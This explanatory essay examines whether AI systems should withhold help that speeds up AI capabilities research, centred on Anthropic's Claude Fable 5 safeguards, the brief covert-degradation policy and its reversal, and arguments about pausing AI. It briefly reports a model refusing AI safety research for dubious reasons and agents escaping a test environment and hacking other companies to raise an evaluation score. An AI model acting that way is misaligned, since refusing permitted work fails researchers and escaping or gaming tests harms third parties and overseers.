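# Should AI Systems Withhold Help That Would Speed Up AI Capabilities Research?

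## The question and its terms

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own AI models to help build the next ones. The models write and run code, fix the computing systems that training depends on, and carry out experiments, while people still set the research priorities. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer* (November 2026). According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the research staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had agents (models that work through a task on their own, over many steps) doing 3.1 working days of effort for every working day of human labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026.

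Some people think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. If they are right, a model that speeds up AI research adds to the danger, and it may be better to withhold some of that help, either by having the developer block requests or by having the model decline them. The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic released a model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that would, without telling the user, weaken its help with building advanced AI. Researchers protested loudly, and within about a day the company gave way and began openly passing such requests to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

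Any restriction of this kind has to slow down the developers it targets without putting an unbearable burden on everyone else's research. Whoever runs it has to be someone the others can trust.

### What capabilities research consists of

Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more capable. To build a language model, staff first gather and filter a vast body of text. In pretraining, the model learns from that text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, count creating datasets among the things AI can already do. Models can also speed up the training code. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview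 was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold on the same task. These multiples depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as the speed-up of a real training run.

A frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, is far too large to train on one chip. Engineers use distributed training, which spreads the run over thousands of chips, so a small fault in the shared software can stop a great deal of work at once. At Anthropic, tens of thousands of training jobs once began to crash after a routine upgrade. The engineer who asked Claude for help gave it little more than some text and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates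 that this would ordinarily take two to three days.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into one that answers questions and carries out tasks, largely by training it on good examples and rewarding good results. Models' help with this stage is more uneven. Owen and Bye tested whether agents could invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, which had never seen the paper, ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

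Chip design is less directly related to the model, but better chips make more training affordable. Ferreira (2026) reported in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that OpenAI's models had helped AMD improve its next flagship graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI training, by as much as 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The work reportedly completed a year of development in less than five months.

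All of these branches depend on experiments. A researcher tries an idea on a small scale, reads the results and decides whether it deserves more computing time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 that suggest the agents are uneven at this work. They finished 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

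Dividing the field by stage, from data to chips, is easy to follow but a little misleading, because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, belong to several stages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, decided against such a division partly for this reason. Its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), named after the US database of the tasks that make up each job, instead sorts more than sixty tasks by activity: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI has since used the same scheme to classify the work of its researchers' agents. In January 2026 most of that work was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the work.

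Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. It often uses the same tools as capabilities research, and a project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how hard the two can be to tell apart from outside. Teams of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for controlling systems smarter than people. Their score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the agents designed every experiment themselves,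 and someone reading only their requests would have seen hypotheses, training code and test scores, much as in any attempt to make a model more capable.

### Forms of withholding, and who decides

Withholding means any deliberate reduction of help. Its plainest form is open refusal, where the model declines to help and the user knows it. Developers can train a model to refuse. Anthropic, for example, describes training Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests as one of several layers of defence.

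Fallback is a milder measure in which the developer passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. This usually happens after a classifier (a program that detects requests or answers in a restricted category) flags the request. The user still gets an answer, often a good one, and can look elsewhere for a better one.

Hidden degradation takes away that choice. The user unknowingly receives deliberately weakened help, so a researcher may drop a sound idea when an experiment fails because of the model's code. Secrecy appeals to developers because people do not look for a way around a restriction they do not know about.

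The bluntest way to withhold help is to deny access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos, the model it based Fable 5 on, to the general public. A developer can also shut out a whole country, with mixed success. The South China Morning Post reported that Claude had long been officially unavailable in China and that users there routinely found workarounds.

These measures all restrict customers. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed restricting the lab instead. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier work, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard reasoned that the frontier would then not advance. By contrast, a lab that restricts its customers may go on using the same model to speed up its own research.

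Whatever form the withholding takes, any of four parties could make the decision. A model can decline on its own judgement in the middle of a task. Its developer can decide in advance, through terms of service and classifiers that act regardless of what the model would have done. Because the developer also trains the model, the two are never fully independent, but in cases nobody foresaw, only the model is present to judge. A state can overrule both. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that the US government ordered a restriction on Fable 5 within days of its release on June 9, 2026. The fourth is an outside body that answers to no single company or government. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that a credible pause would need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It did not name an adjudicator.

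### How this differs from refusing help with a bioweapon

AI developers already train models to refuse some requests, and help with biological weapons is the standard example. A recipe for making a pathogen more lethal is dangerous in itself, and a filter can look for that content in the answer. A fix for a crashing training job, a cleaner dataset or faster training code isn't dangerous in that way. The concern is that such help speeds up the whole field. AISI worries that research could speed up until nobody has time to measure what new models can do, assess the risks and test the safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Fable 5. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, it cited a concern about "accelerating the overall pace of AI development" but said it was uncertain how severe the risk is. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety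 fables* reproduces the passage.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied terms that help separate the two cases. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, where the danger lies in the specifics. Another is an idea hazard, such as the general idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that was already public. Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts at suppression often do this, since an adversary who sees a secret being kept may conclude that it is worth having.

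A request for help with a bioweapon fits the first two of these labels well. Help with AI research falls mostly under another, which Bostrom called a development hazard. In a development hazard, progress in some field of knowledge leads to greater technological, organisational or economic capabilities, which have bad consequences. His example was physics before the Second World War, when much of the research that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb was basic work on quantum theory and particles. A censor reading the papers one at a time would not have found a weapon in any of them.

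Turning away one would-be poisoner is worthwhile even if no other refusal ever matters, but turning away one engineer with a broken training job achieves practically nothing. Withholding help with AI research is useful only if it affects enough of the right work to change how fast a large organisation works. It is also harder to target, because a student and a frontier lab can send the same question about the same error message. They differ only in the purpose and scale of their work, which a single request may not reveal.

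The two cases are still connected. As AISI points out, faster AI research would also lead sooner to models that can help with cyberattacks or biological misuse. A harmless answer today can therefore contribute to a dangerous one later, though only through many other people's work.

### Ideas and labour

Bostrom's catalogue deals with information, but much of what a model gives an AI developer is labour. An idea, as the term is used here, is knowledge that lets people do something they did not know how to do. Labour is work that they understand well enough to ask for and could do themselves, given time and staff. Claude saved Anthropic's engineers the two or three days they would presumably have needed to find the faulty flag. The finding that one obscure setting had disrupted one company's cluster would be of very little use to a rival.

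Restrictions affect ideas and labour differently. An idea is easy to copy, so a single leak can end its secrecy for good. Labour has to be supplied again for each task, so a user who slips one request past a filter gains only that piece of work and must then get the next request through. Even an imperfect restriction on labour can therefore slow someone down. But a developer can replace the withheld labour by hiring more engineers or using a competitor's model that is nearly as good. The effect of withholding help therefore depends on uplift, which is how much faster or better a task is done with the model's help than with the next best means.

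By most accounts from inside the field, a good deal of AI progress is labour. The AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 said that coming up with hypotheses is fast and implementing them is time-consuming, but that both are crucial. Anthropic goes further, borrowing Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. It says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic sells models that do this kind of work, so it has some interest in this view. But the view also fits the agents' poor results in Owen and Bye's test, because the models are strong at carrying out research but still weak at inventing worthwhile methods.

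Human researchers may not keep their advantage over AI models in choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's or the model's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. These figures overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement. On a second set, where the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Still, the models are getting better at choosing the next step, which is closer to having an idea than to writing code.

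Earlier attempts to control dangerous knowledge mainly restricted ideas. The United States classified the principles of nuclear weapons, a federal judge stopped a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, and the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking service, asked to see academics' cryptography papers before publication. How well those secrets held is weak evidence about whether withholding a model's help with debugging training runs would work, because one leak does much less damage when the thing withheld is work rather than an idea. The controls also burdened lawful researchers and led to disputes over who had the right to impose them, and those problems are much closer to what AI developers now face.

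## Why faster AI research might be harmful, and the case for helping anyway

The case for withholding help with capabilities research rests on four premises:

1. Faster capabilities research leaves less time for safety research, and less time for governments and other institutions to adapt, so it makes a catastrophe more likely.
2. Help from AI models makes capabilities research materially faster.
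3. Withholding that help would slow down the whole field, or at least its less careful developers.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up.

The case for withholding help depends on all four claims. Someone can think that AI is moving dangerously fast and still reject withholding, because it would not slow the right people or because the delay would do too much harm.

### What each premise needs

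The worry about speed is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

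In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth promoting, because the world would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help reduce many other dangers. He did not read the principle as a case for advancing safety research while slowing capabilities research. It supports withholding help with capabilities research only for someone who already thinks that AI is, for now, more of a hazard than a remedy.

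*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives one reason faster AI research might be harmful. It separates state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes all at once when a technology arrives. If advanced AI is the largest step risk, an extra year to prepare for it could reduce the total danger even if nobody can delay anything else. But each extra year helps less as researchers solve the easier problems in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Eventually another year of waiting adds more risk from other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, than it removes from AI. By this reasoning, a short delay might be wise, but a delay of centuries would not be.

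Anthropic has weighed the same question without settling it. The short section "Acceleration dynamics" in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists reasons why faster progress might make AI more dangerous or safer. On the dangerous side, researchers would have less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet capable enough to be a serious threat. Developers would get fewer rounds of trial and error on their safeguards, and the wider world would have less chance to understand and regulate AI. On the safer side, faster progress could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It could mean that highly advanced AI is built with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It could also bring that AI about before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress speeds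 up even more.

Anthropic concluded that it isn't obvious which set of reasons is stronger. It also listed ways it might be speeding up its rivals, who might train their models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaks, or benefit from the investment that Anthropic's success attracts to the field. The list did not include customers using Claude for AI research, which the Fable 5 restriction targeted four months later.

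*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue for caution. People in the model learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting also has a downside because people are impatient. Going slowly today keeps open the option of stopping later if they get bad news in the meantime. This supports withholding help only if people can learn something by waiting and somebody is able to stop development.

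AI can do much of the work on a research project without speeding it up much, because the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. The company's research staff nonetheless believe they get several times as much done with Claude as without it.

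The case for withholding help assumes that doing so would slow the right developers. Of its premises, this one gets the least support from the people most worried about the speed of AI progress. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing AI down would probably be a good thing if it could be done effectively, but argued that a pause by one lab would mostly change who is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. That is hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead.

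The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies took a similar position in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They saw a real risk that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduced, thought the letter far too mild and wrote that a bridge would be closed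 immediately if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it was safe.

The letter is good evidence that many insiders accept the premises about danger and speed. It never mentions the idea that one developer can help by refusing its customers, so it does not show that insiders believe this.

Comparing harm and benefit is difficult even when the danger is concrete. In its February report, Anthropic considered extending its strictest filters to every use of its models that might help a well-resourced team create a novel biological weapon. It held back because such broad filters could seriously hamper beneficial life sciences research, and it was unsure whether the benefits of any route to very low risk would outweigh the harm to society. The comparison is even harder for AI research, where the harm is indirect and the benefits reach almost every field.

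### The case for helping anyway

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed argument about the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and might die either from the operation or while waiting.

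In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it. The 1,400 years is how long they would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it then raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This break-even point covers only lifespan and depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

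Withholding help would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, so it is more useful to weigh the deaths during a delay against the risk the delay removes. About 170,000 people die each day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by at least 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% would need the delay to remove only a small part of the risk, but for someone who puts it at 0.5%, even removing all of it would not be enough. In Bostrom's own models, which assume a higher death rate, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to lose from waiting.

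Bostrom also argues that a pause should improve safety more once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) exists than an equally long pause beforehand, because safety researchers could then test AGI itself rather than only its precursors. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Withholding help with research today would instead slow progress before AGI. But his approach works only if someone actually pauses once AGI exists, when the pressure to continue may be strongest.

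In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of reasoning "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65. Part of the disagreement is about whose interests to count. Bostrom's calculations include only people alive now, and he leaves future generations for later work. He acknowledges that counting them can in theory justify even a very long delay if the delay makes extinction less likely.

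Withholding help could also take it away from safety researchers. How much this matters depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more or less than capabilities research. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is six years of unaided research away, and AI help triples the speed of capabilities research, so that it arrives in two. If the same help only doubles the speed of safety research, safety researchers will have done four years' worth of work by then instead of six, and will be less prepared than if nobody had been helped. If it triples the speed of safety research too, they will have done the same six years' worth. If it speeds up safety research more than that, withholding it leaves them worse prepared. The Claude agents' success with the problem of supervising stronger models suggests that some safety research can speed up enormously, at least where progress is easy to score.

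Mowshowitz quoted a commenter who used to think that slowing down was pointless. After seeing how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers, the commenter came to think that an extra six months might decide how things turn out. That is a reason to slow capabilities research while letting safety researchers keep their agents, whereas a blanket restriction would take agents away from both groups.

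AI does much less to speed up institutions than to speed up safety research. As Anthropic put it, more intelligence can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates. Even if safety research keeps pace with capabilities research, faster progress leaves legislators and regulators less time to respond. The need for institutions to adapt is therefore a stronger reason for slowing down than the need for more safety research.

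More capable models also help with defence. Anthropic's Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing important software, and fixing them became harder than finding them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on this approach, because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to attack with than to defend against. Glasswing is also an awkward example for opponents of withholding, because it shows that a developer can give defenders a powerful model while keeping it from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

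Competition is the objection that has most visibly changed a developer's policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the labs might be safer if they all slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, nevertheless committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

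On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its word. Anthropic's argument is convenient for a company that would lose business by stopping, though that does not make it wrong.

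Still, one lab can sometimes pause without the others. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. A pause after an emergency is easier to justify to investors than an open-ended one, so this example weakens the race objection only a little.

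The usual answer to the objection is coordination. In a September 2026 letter, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the frontier labs to pace development together, calling this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that a global pause is achievable without China and points out that Anthropic's June report never mentions the country.

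In July 2026, some supporters of open research published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They credited much innovation to the tradition of learning from existing technology and building on it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. In reply, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments and the use of models in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights.

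Openness also helps people find mistakes. AISI, an outside tester, discovered that Claude Opus 4.5 would sometimes refuse to take part in AI safety research for dubious reasons, though Anthropic says these refusals are rare and easy to get around. Because AISI was invited to test the model before its release, the episode is a good argument for letting outsiders examine a model, but a weaker one for giving everyone unrestricted use of it.

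### Three different policies

The four premises don't settle whom a developer should refuse to help, or with what work. It could withhold help from everyone, only from less careful developers, or only with certain kinds of work. Each policy depends on different assumptions.

If the worry is speed, the most direct response is to withhold help from everyone, including the developer's own staff, because a breakthrough shortens the time available no matter who makes it. But a company that does this alone slows itself without slowing its rivals, so the race objection applies fully. Safety researchers also lose their tools. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if AI helps capabilities research more than safety research, or if institutions make good use of the extra time. A company could avoid much of these drawbacks by exempting itself, but it would then be slowing its competitors but not itself,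 which needs a different justification.

The race objection can be used to argue for withholding help only from less careful developers. If the danger is that careless labs will set the pace, AI systems should help slow them down and give careful labs as much help as possible. This argument doesn't require faster research to be dangerous in general, only when careless labs do it. In 2002, Bostrom took a similar view of countries, arguing that a development that aids attack and defence equally is neutral for security but advantageous if a responsible country makes it.

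But someone has to decide who should be denied access, and a company with a leading model has a commercial reason to judge its rivals careless. Governments may use cruder criteria. Goldstein recounts that the US government's order on Fable 5 required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and nationality is a poor guide to how careful a researcher is. Restricting a model also does little to slow careless developers unless they depend on it. Even if the policy works, it gives the leader a bigger lead, which helps safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Mowshowitz doubts that labs will often be willing to use up their whole lead this way.

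Withholding help only with certain kinds of work is closest to differential technological development, and it is roughly what Anthropic tried with Fable 5. A developer might, for example, keep helping people test models for dangerous behaviour but withhold help with very large training runs. It would not have to judge anyone's character, and safety researchers could keep most of their tools. But the two kinds of work have to be separable, and the mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that useful and harmful work could be separated in any technology. He wrote that such a separation "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade", in a passage that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes.

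For AI, a boundary that lasts a decade might be enough, since someone who wants two or three more years before AI can build its own successors does not need a permanent one. Deciding where to put even a temporary boundary is harder, because safety research and capabilities research can look so alike. A developer that draws it narrowly enough to spare safety research will also let through a good deal of capabilities research, and one that draws it broadly will come close to withholding help from everyone.

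## How an AI company withholds help: detection, fallback and hidden degradation

A developer that wants to withhold help with only certain kinds of work has to identify those requests among millions of ordinary ones and decide how to handle them. Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5 is one example. Fable 5 has the same weights, the numbers that training produces, as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. The two products differ in the safeguards around the model, so anything Mythos 5 does that Fable 5 doesn't is due to those safeguards.

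### From request to answer

Every request to Fable 5 goes through a set of classifiers, each of which detects a particular topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples of the last topic are building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for distributed training, and designing chips for machine learning. It expects the vast majority of AI research and development to be unaffected.

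Such a classifier usually scores each request by how closely it resembles the restricted work, and the developer chooses the score at which to act. A low threshold catches more of the work the developer wants to stop, but also more of the work it would allow. Anthropic chose a low threshold. It says it prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would work on precision (the share of flags that are correct) afterwards.

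Anthropic used open fallback from the first day for flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and distillation, but initially chose hidden degradation for those about frontier AI development.

### The version of June 9

Anthropic has since rewritten the original passage of the system card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that appeared the day after the release, reproduces it in full. Flagged requests would stay with Fable 5, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic named three methods it might use to make the help less effective:

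- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user never sees.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity while it works, to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small add-on, so that a slightly different version can answer certain requests.

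With any of these, the user gets a fluent answer from what looks like the model they are paying for. Anthropic wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully and that its behaviour would otherwise hardly change. Critics called this sabotage. Anthropic's description doesn't mention planting errors on purpose, but a user who received a faulty answer could not rule that out.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, coming from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

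The policy was public from the start but easy to miss, because it took up one passage on page 13 of a 319-page document. In the launch announcement, the company listed the other three topics and promised that users would always learn when a classifier had sent them to another model. It left out the fourth topic, an omission the essay calls misleading.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the contract behind them

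Anthropic said it worried mainly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It added in the June 9 text that recent models had become able to speed up their own development.

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, saw a tension here. The two positions are compatible, since a model can save a rival many days of work without doubling anyone's pace. But Anthropic evidently restricts its customers at a much lower level of capability than the level at which, under its own safety policy, it would treat the model as dangerously accelerating research.

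The other reason was that Anthropic already contractually forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing products or services. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's consumer terms, which extend this to training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", and calls the clause absurdly broad. If Anthropic enforced it literally, it could cover a good deal of university coursework.

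Other developers have had similar clauses. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's 2024 Gemini API terms barred using the service to do so. Terms about output are aimed mostly at distillation, which developers have also tried to prevent by technical means. Anthropic has its distillation classifier, and when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and writes Interconnects, believes such reasoning is unusually good material for training other models. He suspects that labs can't fully prevent it from leaking without making their models less intelligent.

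The restriction on frontier AI development covers the use of Claude's labour. A rival that asks Claude to repair its training cluster copies nothing from Claude, so a safeguard that looks only for copying would let the request through.

A contract also does little to stop a determined rival. The developer has to discover who is behind an account before it can sue or ban them, and by then it has already given the help. Anthropic says in the system card that classifiers let it avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Understanding AI took this to mean rivals, especially in China. Anthropic later confirmed that foreign adversaries were the primary target, according to Mowshowitz, who considers terms of service and account bans almost useless against them.

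### The objections and the reversal

The protests came from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Lambert told his readers that he could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own profession. He objected less to the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, which he found frustrating but consistent. He objected more that Anthropic had a working method of open fallback and had dropped it only for the field in which it competes. He asked why there was no classifier that openly sent AI research requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic introduced one soon afterwards.

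Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was worried about the reputation of AI safety. He wrote in a post that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, pointed out that research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease now also involves AI, and feared that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when it got to that part. Jeremy Howard's proposal to restrict the leading lab instead of its customers was part of the same protest.

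The worry extended to developers whom Anthropic was almost certainly not targeting, such as Jonathon Ready. Ready runs a small travel app and trained two AI models for it, one that represents text as numbers and one that sorts search results. He was also fine-tuning CLIP, a model that links images and text and that had been a frontier research project five years earlier. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), he asks what a developer should conclude when Claude gives bad advice about such a component. The developer can't tell whether the model misunderstood, the problem has no solution, or a hidden policy took effect. Nothing in the policy allowed Ready to confirm that he wasn't a target.

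Anthropic backed down on June 10. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a fuller explanation from the company's developer account. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company had chosen an invisible safeguard because it could aim one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It now said that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why.

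Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. From that week, it visibly sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable public model. Mowshowitz gave the speed of the reversal top marks and the explanation a B-minus. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. Anthropic had already lost some of that trust earlier in the year, when developers complained that it had quietly made its Claude Code tool worse. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of restriction entirely.

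### How the restriction works now

In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request now goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model, and a notice tells the user which model answered. The API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category code. A developer who still wants an answer can write software that retries with another model, or can set Anthropic's servers to do so automatically. An automated system with neither arrangement will stop at that step.

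Anthropic warned at the time of the change that users might see more false positives. A commenter on the *Thoughts* essay soon described one. The commenter was using Fable 5 to check, and try to fix, some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper when Opus 4.8 took over.

It is unclear how much traffic the visible version affects. Anthropic removed the 0.03% estimate from the revised system card without replacing it. The published figures cover all of Fable 5's classifiers together, and they vary with the type of work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reports that any safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of long technical tasks in a command-line environment, Anthropic recorded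 a safety refusal in 20.9% of attempts, after which Opus 4.8 completed the task. Most of those flags probably concerned cybersecurity, but long tasks give the classifiers more chances to trigger, and AI research consists largely of long tasks.

Anthropic relaxed some of these safeguards in August 2026, cutting the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

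The restriction on AI development continued after the first model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes a safety test of the complete product in which blocks related to AI research and development caused it to fall back to Opus 5. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and the September document can't show whether the newer model has the same restriction.

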